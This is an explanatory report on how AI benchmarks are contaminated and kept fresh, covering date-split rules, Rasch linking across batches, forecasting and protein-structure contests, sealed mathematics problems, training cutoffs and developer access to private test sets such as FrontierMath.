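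Eligibility rules also differ. SWE-rebench compares a task's date with the model's release date, not its training cutoff. GPT-5.4 scores 62.8% on the February 2026 tasks (SWE-rebench, 2026), but its version name is dated March 5, 2026, so the score counts as possibly contaminated. Under a rule based on its August 2025 training cutoff, the same tasks would count as clean. The release rule is safer because outsiders can verify a release date and a developer may keep adjusting a model after the stated cutoff. Its drawback is that a new model has no eligible tasks at launch, when people most want a score.

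### Comparing scores from different batches

If a model scores 60% in spring and its successor scores 58% on new items in autumn, the successor may be worse, or the autumn items may be harder.

Part of the difference can come from the mix of items. In LiveCodeBench's original study, GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium ones and 4.2% of the hard ones. At those rates, it would score 55% on a batch with 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard problems, but 33% on a batch with 20% easy, 40% medium and 40% hard problems. The study avoided this distortion by weighting the three groups equally, which gave an overall score of 41.9%. That works as long as each difficulty label means the same thing in every batch.

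Exam boards have long dealt with the more general problem by linking, which uses something common to both tests to put their scores on one scale. For AI benchmarks, the common element can be a set of unchanged older models, called anchors, that take every batch. The simplest method assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − z,

where p is the chance of passing, θ is the model's ability and z is the difficulty of the item. The left side is the log-odds of passing. This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who worked it out on reading and intelligence tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page fits it to the results of 134 AI systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks. With a fifth of the results held back, the model predicted them with an AUC of 0.941, so it describes this kind of data well. That does not test whether it also works between batches of different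 items.

Suppose the anchors score 60% on batch A and 50% on batch B. Their log-odds are 0.405 on A and 0 on B, so B is harder by 0.405. A new model that scores 58% on B has log-odds of 0.323 there, so its expected log-odds on A are 0.323 + 0.405 = 0.728, or about 67%. Adding the anchors' 10-point difference gives nearly the same result, 68%, but addition fails near the top of the scale, where a model with 95% on B would get 105% on A. The log-odds method gives 97%. It is still an approximation when applied to averages, because the items within a batch differ in difficulty.

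The calculation assumes that the anchors' scores are clean. Suppose some of batch A leaked into the anchors' training data, and they would have scored 55% on it without the leak. Then B is harder by only 0.201, and the new model's 58% corresponds to 63% on A. The evaluator's reported 67% is about 4 points too high. If the anchors would have scored 50% on A without the leak, the batches are equally hard and the entire 9-point adjustment is wrong. Contamination in the anchors therefore makes newer models appear to have improved more than they have. Outdated knowledge in the anchors causes an error in the same direction.

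### One month of drift

AI-Radar, a technology news site, published many of the scores from SWE-rebench's January 2026 batch of 48 tasks. Eight of the systems it listed were also tested on the February batch of 57 tasks.

| System | January | February | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 52.9% | 58.4% | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | 0.55 |
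| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 0.84 |

Every system's score rose within a month, so the test must have become easier. Kimi K2.5 gained 20 points, which on its own might look like an improvement in the model. Five of the eight changes in log-odds lie between 0.55 and 0.61, close to the equal changes the Rasch model would predict. The other three fit less well, and Kimi K2.5 overtook Kimi K2 Thinking, which had been almost 6 points ahead.

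Along with the tasks, SWE-rebench changed its method in February. It stopped showing models a worked example, removed a limit of 80 steps per task, and began telling models the names of the functions that some tests call. The first two changes should not have affected Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, because it runs with its own instructions, and it improved least. This suggests that much of the rise came from the new method rather than easier tasks, although one system on about 50 tasks is weak evidence. The organizers could have settled the question by running a few models on the February tasks with both methods.

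The table also shows why one anchor is not enough. If a new model scores 60% in February, the equivalent January score is 39% with GLM-5 as the only anchor and 46% with Kimi K2 Thinking. Averaging the seven systems that ran in SWE-rebench's own agent program gives 44%.

Anchors also have to remain available. SWE-rebench regularly retires older models from its leaderboard, and companies shut down hosted models. An open-weight model that the evaluator has stored is a safer anchor. Where possible, running all the models of interest on the same batch is better than linking.

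### Small batches and hurried graders

A batch of 57 tasks is too small to separate models of similar ability. The first 20 entries in SWE-rebench's February ranking lie within 7.3 points of each other, or about four tasks. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, which implies a standard error of about 6 points for a new set of similar tasks. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but not enough to rank the top 20.

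Contests have the same limitation. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which MathArena uses, has two versions a year with 15 problems each. At a score of 80%, the standard error on 30 problems is 7 percentage points.

SWE-rebench's organizers responded by making the batches larger. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 new tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. At a pass rate of 60%, going from 57 to 110 tasks cuts the standard error from about 6.5 to 4.7 points. But the wait for a new test is also longer, and a model released in the middle of the period can be tested only on the later tasks.

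Collecting tasks quickly makes faulty ones more likely. SWE-rebench collects its tasks automatically and acknowledges that some may be badly described or unsolvable. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it never solved 14 of the 57. The scores don't show how many of those 14 are hard and how many are broken.

Broken tasks also distort comparisons over time. A model that can solve 80% of sound tasks scores 72% on a batch where 10% of the tasks are unsolvable, and 60% on a batch where 25% are. Linking corrects for this only roughly, because unsolvable tasks lower a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's.

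*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to build a reliable grader. The benchmark has 322 contest problems in which the solution must request information from a judging program, and Li and colleagues plan to refresh it every six months. AI models wrote the first version of each judging program, which was accepted only if it agreed with the official verdicts on 30 human solutions and rejected 15 deliberately damaged ones. After three rounds of corrections, 31 problems still needed human experts. These problems are harder to grade than most, but if a benchmark's developers skipped such checks to meet a monthly deadline, a similar share of its graders could easily be faulty.

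Contest problems have an advantage here because the organizers have already checked them for human participants, but LiveCodeBench's maintainers still publish a list of problems with wrong tests or more than one acceptable answer. LeetCode does not publish its complete tests, so LiveCodeBench's developers had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies more on people. Programming olympiad medalists annotate each problem by hand, which probably limits how quickly the benchmark can grow.

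### From test item to training data

Publishing a batch lets others check the results, but it also gives developers new training material. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) offers all 860 tasks for download, each with a ready-made environment for running the tests. Developers need this kind of material for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. SWE-rebench's collection system builds on one that Nebius had developed to gather training tasks for programming agents.

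A developer may also train a model on older batches alone. This follows the rule on dates, but the model learns how SWE-rebench describes tasks and what its tests tend to check. Later scores can then rise faster than the model's general programming ability. Linking cannot remove this effect, because the older anchor models were not trained this way.

### Generating variants of old items

An evaluator can change old problems instead of waiting for new ones. A program can insert new numbers into a template, or a language model can reword the question. There is good evidence that this stops models from simply reciting memorized answers, since Schaeffer and colleagues' contaminated models failed almost completely on altered problems.

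It is harder to show that a variant measures the same ability as the original. Changed requirements can make a task harder, as they may have done in MaxxBench, and rewording can remove the usual drop in scores on newer material without proving that the model was clean. Wu and colleagues also warn that language models may introduce mistakes when they paraphrase test items. Their own program uses fixed templates and real articles, but human checkers still found wrong answers in 3.3% of the simpler questions and 2.7% of those that combine several facts. Such errors hardly matter for a model that scores 60%, but they could account for about a third of the apparent mistakes of one that scores 90%.

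A large number of variants can also make a score look more precise than it is. If 1,000 items consist of 20 variants of each of 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template, the formula for grouped items shows that they give only as much precision as about 95 independent items. Developers can also generate their own variants if they know the templates. Variants are therefore more useful for checking whether a high score on an old benchmark depends on the exact wording than as a replacement for new problems.

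### Keeping the test private

A permanently private test set is never published, and it can stay the same for years, so nobody needs to link different batches. In its February report, OpenAI called for more benchmarks of this kind, with experts writing the tasks privately, but acknowledged that they take a lot of resources.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a recent example with 100 programming tasks. Working engineers started from real open-source code and wrote a change request, a reference solution and a grader for each task. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For almost half the tasks, the grader also had to score other solutions correctly, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. Pigott published 24 tasks and kept 76 private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.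 Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%.

The split between public and private tasks could later be used to check for contamination. If a future model does much better on the 24 public tasks than older models' results would suggest, but not on the 76 private ones, it has probably trained on the public tasks. The check would detect only large effects. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of about 9 points.

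Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current leading models. Choosing tasks this way keeps a test useful for longer, but it can bias the ranking. A model whose failures were used to select the tasks will score lower than an equally good model that wasn't used in the selection.

Private tests can also be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) has only ten tasks. It uses code licensed from companies, which is not on the public internet, so the source material is protected as well as the tasks. The company ran each of eight systems eight times on every task, but the 640 runs give little evidence of how the systems would do on other tasks. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had beaten it by 17 points on Pigott's tasks. This disagreement is not surprising, because the two tests used different agent programs and different kinds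 of code, and with ten tasks the standard error could be as high as 15 points.

Outsiders cannot examine a private test, and the problem is greatest when a developer tests its own models. Ganhotra's example is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not describe the tasks or report how other companies' models did, and readers cannot check whether the result is correct.

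Because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were public, an outside reader was able to describe the benchmark's faults one day after OpenAI recommended it. If the tasks had been private, people might have gone on trusting the scores. An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by keeping each batch secret until the models have been tested on it, then publishing the tasks, graders and answers. LiveBench's delayed publication works roughly this way. The drawback is that the evaluator has to write a new batch every time.

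## Can models be tested on questions whose answers nobody has published?

A private test stays uncontaminated only while everyone who has seen the answers keeps them secret. Testers can avoid relying on long-kept secrets by asking questions whose answers have never been public. Either nobody knows the answer yet, as with next month's inflation rate, or somebody knows it and is withholding it, as with a theorem a mathematician has proved but not posted online.

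Questions about future events need no secret answer key because the answers don't exist yet. But testers have to wait for the results, and they can only ask about things that events will settle. Questions with known but withheld answers can be graded immediately and cover more abilities, but someone has to keep the answers secret, and the ideas needed to work them out may already be public.

### How forecasting benchmarks work

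ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on the probabilities they assign to events that have not yet been decided. It releases a new set of questions every two weeks, and entrants have a day to answer. A program writes some questions by filling templates with data series such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people trade on events or estimate their probabilities. The benchmark stores the forecasts, takes the outcomes from the same sources, and adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits. A preliminary ranking, based only on the template questions, is usually ready after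 about ten days.

Metaculus runs its own series, FutureEval, in seasons. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus reports that 173 bots (automated forecasters, most of them built by outside developers) competed on 297 questions that season. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten bots for the main comparison by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, which avoids the bias of selecting and judging bots on the same questions.

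Prophet Arena, a live benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It gives every model the same news reports and market prices, so differences in search skill don't affect the results. It scores the probabilities each model gives and calculates what the model would have earned by betting on them.

### How close the bots have come

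FutureEval compares the median forecast of the ten bots with that of the ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots assigned to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals assigned to it. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or about −15. The seasonal averages below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

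| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a 95% margin of roughly 6 points either way, so either team could still have a real advantage, but a gap as large as those of early 2025 is very unlikely. In spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly made up for it by winning by larger margins on the questions where they did better.

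The comparison also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The teams tied, but professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, ranks people and bots together. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, and no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

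Fifty questions are too few to establish that the best bot is better than the best person, because the winner of a large field is usually lucky as well as skilled. The significance of a rank also depends on who the competitors are. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring Cup when ranked against 1,130 people, and also 33rd when ranked against only the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. The first result places the bot near the top of the field, and the second places it below the middle.

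The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, on ForecastBench. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two groups answered different questions. The comparison therefore depends on the same kind of statistical linking that can mislead when a benchmark changes its items. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

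### What a good forecasting score measures

A system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price supplied with each one. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether entrants had improved on that price. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

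Even if a model forecasts better than the market, showing this takes many questions. Suppose the market assigns a 70% chance to events whose true probability is 80%, and the model correctly assigns 80%. The model's expected Brier score is better by (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, but the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. The tester would need about 500 independent questions like this one for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the 5% significance level.

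Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the parity claim because an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does. It describes a case in which superforecasters had no signal from the US Federal Reserve, barely changed their forecasts, and turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and one favorable case is weak evidence. The objection is still a reason for testers to report a model's improvement over the market price as well as its raw score. Prophet Arena's betting measure is similar, since a forecast copied from the price gives no reason to bet.

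Template questions have no market price to copy, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that they involve looking up data and working out how often similar things have happened, which suits language models particularly well. It considers market questions in some ways a better test of judgment about unusual events.

Scores in forecasting contests also depend on both the model and the software around it. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, searched several news and web services in parallel and combined several runs. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt. GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3, ahead of its successor GPT-5.2 with 8.6. But GPT-5.1's 95% interval overlapped with those of the next eleven bots, so almost 300 questions were not enough to rank these models reliably. None of the same-prompt bots reached the top ten of the full tournament.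 At least one had done so in each earlier tournament, so the outside developers' systems had probably pulled ahead.

### Why questions about the past are a poor substitute

Researchers keep using backtests because they give results at once. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of leak. The model may have met the outcome in training, or the evidence it receives during the test may contain later information. Using recent questions prevents only the first. Researchers cannot tell from scores alone how much either leak has helped, and instructions don't solve the problem. Zhang and Stadie cite earlier experiments in which prompts failed to stop models from using what they remembered.

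"Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters," by Paleka and colleagues, warns that web search can give a model information from after the question's date. Suppose a tester asks for a forecast as of March 1 and limits the model's search to pages dated earlier. A page updated in April may still carry its February date. The ranking of unchanged pages can also give away the outcome. If an obscure official became a minister in April, a search engine may now rank old articles about her highly because people have been reading them since. A complete copy of the web from March 1 would solve this, but someone would have had to make it at the time.

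Paleka and colleagues also warn about questions chosen with hindsight. Suppose chief executives leave 2% of companies in a given quarter. A tester writes questions from later news reports, and because resignations make news, half of the questions concern companies whose chief executive did leave. A well-informed forecaster who says 2% each time gets a Brier score of

0.5 × 0.98² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.48,

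whereas one who always says 50% gets 0.25. This is a milder form of the forecaster's dilemma from weather verification. The test also rewards a model for guessing why someone bothered to ask. People who write questions about the future can choose badly too, but they cannot choose by outcome.

### Protein structures that only a laboratory knows

Biologists have tested predictions of protein shapes against withheld answers since 1994, in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take years, while finding the amino acid sequence is easy. Every two years, laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give the organizers its sequence and keep the shape private.

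The organizers then release the sequences one after another over several months. Automated systems have about three days to predict each protein's structure, and human teams have about three weeks. Both can submit up to five predictions per protein. Once the laboratory supplies the experimental structure, a program calculates how closely each prediction matches it. Independent assessors interpret the results without knowing which team made which prediction, and everyone meets at the end of the year to discuss the results. If a structure becomes public too early, the organizers can cancel that target.

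The best-known measure, GDT, aligns the prediction with the experimental structure and averages the four percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter). In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, which persuaded many biologists that it had largely solved the problem for single proteins. A backtest could hardly have persuaded them so quickly, because AlphaFold's developers had trained it on the public archive of known structures.

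Even when the answers are secret, some targets are less new than others. Many proteins have relatives whose structures are already public, and a system can get much of a structure right by adapting one of those. CASP's assessors therefore report results separately for proteins with and without such templates. Evaluators of AI models could do the same by recording how closely each withheld problem resembles published work.

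### Fresh olympiads

Mathematics contests keep their problems secret until the day of the contest, so a model trained earlier has not seen them. In March 2025, MathArena's researchers gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and experienced judges graded the proofs. Every model in the first round earned less than 5% of the points, although several did well on contests that ask only for a final number. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out soon afterwards, earned about 25%.

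That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an unreleased system had earned 35 of 42 points on the new International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The best public model in MathArena's test earned about 13. These scores are long out of date as measures of what AI can do, but they are still useful examples because nobody could attribute the gold medals to leaked solutions. However, the low scores in March do not show that contamination had inflated earlier results, since writing a complete proof is harder than finding a numerical answer.

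### Sealed research problems

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to research. A group of mathematicians collected ten questions from their own work that they had answered but not published. They posted the questions with encrypted answers, invited anyone to try them with AI, and released the answers about a week later.

Encryption protected the answers but did not control how people used the questions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases the organizers found it hard to tell how much a mathematician had helped. The organizers had also tried the questions on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand. They turned off data sharing but knew that Google would still keep the conversations for at least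 3 days and OpenAI for at least 30.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter version. Problem authors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI unless its provider kept no data. The organizers dropped two candidate problems because a model or a search led to a published result that more or less gave the answer. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models and ran every system themselves, with one attempt, a 24-hour limit and no human help. Two or three specialists then graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it needed at most minor corrections.

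| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Best system | No official score | ProofCouncil, 6 or 7 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's public model | No official score | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
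| Cost of the best system | Not recorded | $3,200 | $1,888 |

The June ranges come from Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. They are ranges because some solutions were close to the boundary between minor and major corrections. ProofCouncil, from an academic team, has models from several companies work on a problem together. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten October problems. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none.

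The organizers did not rerun ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model they had tested in June, on the October problems, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from better models. The October round allowed longer proofs, which suggests that its problems were harder, and that would make the real improvement larger. But a score of 7 out of 10 has a standard error of about 14 percentage points for a new set of similar problems. ProofCouncil's two-problem lead over GPT-6 Astra in October is also weak evidence by itself that it is the better system. If two equally good systems get different results on exactly two problems, there is a 50% chance that the same system solves both.

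The June results also show that sealing an answer prevents direct contamination but not derivative contamination. One problem resembled another that its author had already solved in print. Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting the earlier proof, and several solutions copied the author's terminology and labels without citing him. Whether this inflates the score depends on what the test is for. Adapting a known proof is a useful research skill, but it is weaker evidence of how a system would do on a problem with no close precedent. No system made substantial progress on the June problem in metric geometry.

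Each round takes the organizers months and uses up its ten problems, because they publish everything afterwards. Recruiting thirty specialists to check proofs by hand is also hard to repeat. A test can avoid secret answers and human graders by using unsolved problems and having a computer check the proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

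No answer key can leak from such a test, but the test cannot rank models when almost all of them score zero. The list will also get shorter as people and machines solve the problems and publish the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their controls do not remove contamination entirely, because the literature may already contain much of a solution in parts that nobody has put together.

### Judging research ideas by what happens later

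Most abilities can't be tested against future events. No event will settle whether a summary was faithful or an explanation was clear, for example. Testers can widen the range somewhat by finding later events that depend on the quality they want to measure. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific judgment. Models receive papers and records from before a chosen date and predict which of four new papers will be cited most, which award a paper will win, what a researcher will work on next, or how well a model will score on a benchmark. A program can write and grade such questions, so the test has more than 30,000 items.

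The models work offline with a fixed collection of files, which prevents leaks through web search. When they could explore these files, their accuracy rose from near zero to about two thirds on researchers' future work and by about 10 points on citations, but it hardly changed on awards. Awards were difficult to predict in any case. Random guessing among the four possible levels would be right 25% of the time, while the best of eleven models was right 33.6% of the time on papers from after the chosen date, and five did worse than guessing.

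Citations and awards are imperfect measures of an idea's quality, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They counted citations of 2025 conference papers in November of the same year, so a model had to predict early attention, which depends partly on how well known the authors are. A model could do well by learning what is fashionable. The test therefore widens the range of testable questions to include forecasts about research, but it tests judgments of research's value only indirectly.

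*Proof of Time* is also mostly a time-split test, because Ye and colleagues ran the models after the citations and awards were known. The exception is its questions about the following year's best benchmark scores, which had no answers yet. The other tasks could also be run prospectively if testers stored the models' forecasts and waited for the outcomes. Citation counts after a few months would again mainly measure early attention. Counts after several years would measure influence better, but developers would have long since replaced the tested models.

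## What can still leak past a split by date?

A time-split test assumes that a model cannot have seen an item dated after its training cutoff. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of February 2025 and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) of February 2026 as recent contests that can reduce the risk of contamination for models with earlier cutoffs. A split by date works only if the contest date and the model's cutoff are both correct, the problems were really new on the contest date, and the model cannot find the answers while it works.

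### What a training cutoff leaves out

Anthropic has published two dates for Claude Opus 4.6's training data. Its help page gives August 2025, while the model's system card lists public internet text up to May 2025. Both may be accurate, because the card's date applies only to the internet text. The card gives no dates for the other sources, which include material from third parties and contractors, data that Anthropic generated itself, and data from users who agreed to its use in training. A tester who relied on the card would count a contest from July 2025 as clean, even though the help page's date implies that the training data could include it.

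Paleka and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), warn that developers don't intend their published cutoffs to separate training data from test data. A stated date may cover only pretraining, and user ratings collected later can carry a little newer information into the model. They find that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past the stated date.

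Imprecise cutoff dates cause trouble too. If a developer gives the cutoff as "August 2025", a careful tester can count only items from September 1 onward. Alibaba gives the cutoff of Qwen3.5 as just "2026", so by the same reasoning no item from before January 2027 would count.

Asking the model for its cutoff is worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses questions about dated facts to find where a model's knowledge ends, reports three dates for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024, the model's answers stopped being reliable after September 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. A tester who relied on the model's answer would treat as new almost three years of material that the model may have been trained on.

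Answers can also leak past a split at the measured date. That date marks where a model's knowledge becomes thin, but a single document from a later month can be enough to leak an answer. GPT-OSS-120B did not reliably decline questions about later events, as its refusal rate rose from 5.9% to only 32.2%.

The best countermeasure is SWE-rebench's rule of counting from the release date. Paleka and colleagues call that date a strict upper bound, except that developers can update the system prompt (the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation), which may then mention recent facts.

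### Models that change after release

A hosted model can change after its release. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MathArena* that a developer could in theory update a model with a new contest's problems before the researchers test it. They consider the risk minimal because they test within hours or at most a few days, and training takes much longer. This argument is good for training but weaker for system prompts and search tools, which a company can change quickly.

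Testers sometimes have little control over which version of a model they get. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of GPT-5.2 Pro that Epoch ran by hand on the ChatGPT website because requests through its own software kept timing out. On a website, the developer decides which version and hidden instructions a visitor gets. A tester can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version where the developer offers one, recording the time of every request, and repeating a fixed set of old questions before and after the test. The repeated questions would reveal a large change but probably not a small one. Testers can avoid the problem by using a stored copy of an open-weight model.

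### Old material with a new date

Contest organizers try to write original problems but don't always succeed. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of the affected problems were among the easier ones, and the researchers concluded that they did not affect the overall results.

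The arithmetic supports that conclusion for strong models. If a model would solve 90% of those eight problems unaided, having seen them can add at most 10% of 8/30, or 2.7 points, to its AIME score. A weaker model that would solve only half of them could gain up to 13 points. The true number of leaked problems may be higher than eight, because the agent could miss a problem that had circulated in another language or in a printed book. Testers can run the same search on every new item and report the score with and without the matches.

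New contest problems also soon predate the cutoffs of newer models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025, whose problems came out before both of the model's published cutoffs. The model scored 99.79%, and Anthropic said contamination may have inflated the result.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters that it applied to the training data to keep out test material. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another split texts into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of them with a test. The third looked for canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters that some test authors put in their files so that developers can recognize and exclude them. Reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still got through.

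The effect is visible in a transcript of Opus 4.5 working on a problem about the divisors of 2025. The model calculated a probability of 27,903/32,768 and then had to add the numerator and denominator. It wrote 237 instead of their sum, 60,671. The correct answer to the problem is 237, but it does not follow from the model's calculation. Anthropic recommends that test authors and people who publish model answers include canary strings in what they publish. This helps only with copies that keep the string, so it cannot replace a test on later problems.

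Programming tasks have a less obvious version of the same weakness, because a task's date is usually the date of the fix, not of the code around it. Suppose a project accepted a fix in March 2026. The bug report and a first draft of the fix may have been public since November 2025, and most of the surrounding code may be ten years old. A model with a January 2026 cutoff could have read all of that. Jarmak (2026) says in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a passing score supports a claim about ability only if the solution is independent of earlier exposure.

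It is unclear how much familiarity with a project helps a model, and whether that counts as inflation depends on how the score is used. A model's knowledge of Django is a real advantage to a programmer who works on Django, but a score that benefits from it overstates how well the model would do on a company's private code. A tester can date each task by its earliest public trace instead of the final fix, or use code that was never public, as Specific Labs did with its ten licensed tasks.

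### Access before publication

Private items have no publication date, so a split by date has to use the date each developer first received them. Developers' access to private items became a public dispute in January 2025 over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems that Epoch AI had announced in November 2024.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could not disclose OpenAI's involvement until OpenAI gave permission, shortly before announcing its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side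 said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and a commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the held-out problems with those for which OpenAI has the solutions, which makes it possible to look for an effect of having them. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, Epoch holds the solutions back |
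|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI could not see. A leak would produce the opposite result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of them held out. Most likely, the held-out problems are easier. If so, the comparison can't rule out that OpenAI's access to the other problems inflated scores on them, because the difference in difficulty could hide some inflation.

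The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. With 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the gap is about 7.6 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more. Other companies' models would be a useful control because they had no access to any of the solutions. If they show the same gaps, differences in difficulty explain the gaps.

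Early access can also raise scores without any training on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues count it as contamination when a developer uses a benchmark's results to choose between models or training settings. A developer can do this without breaking a promise not to train on the problems.

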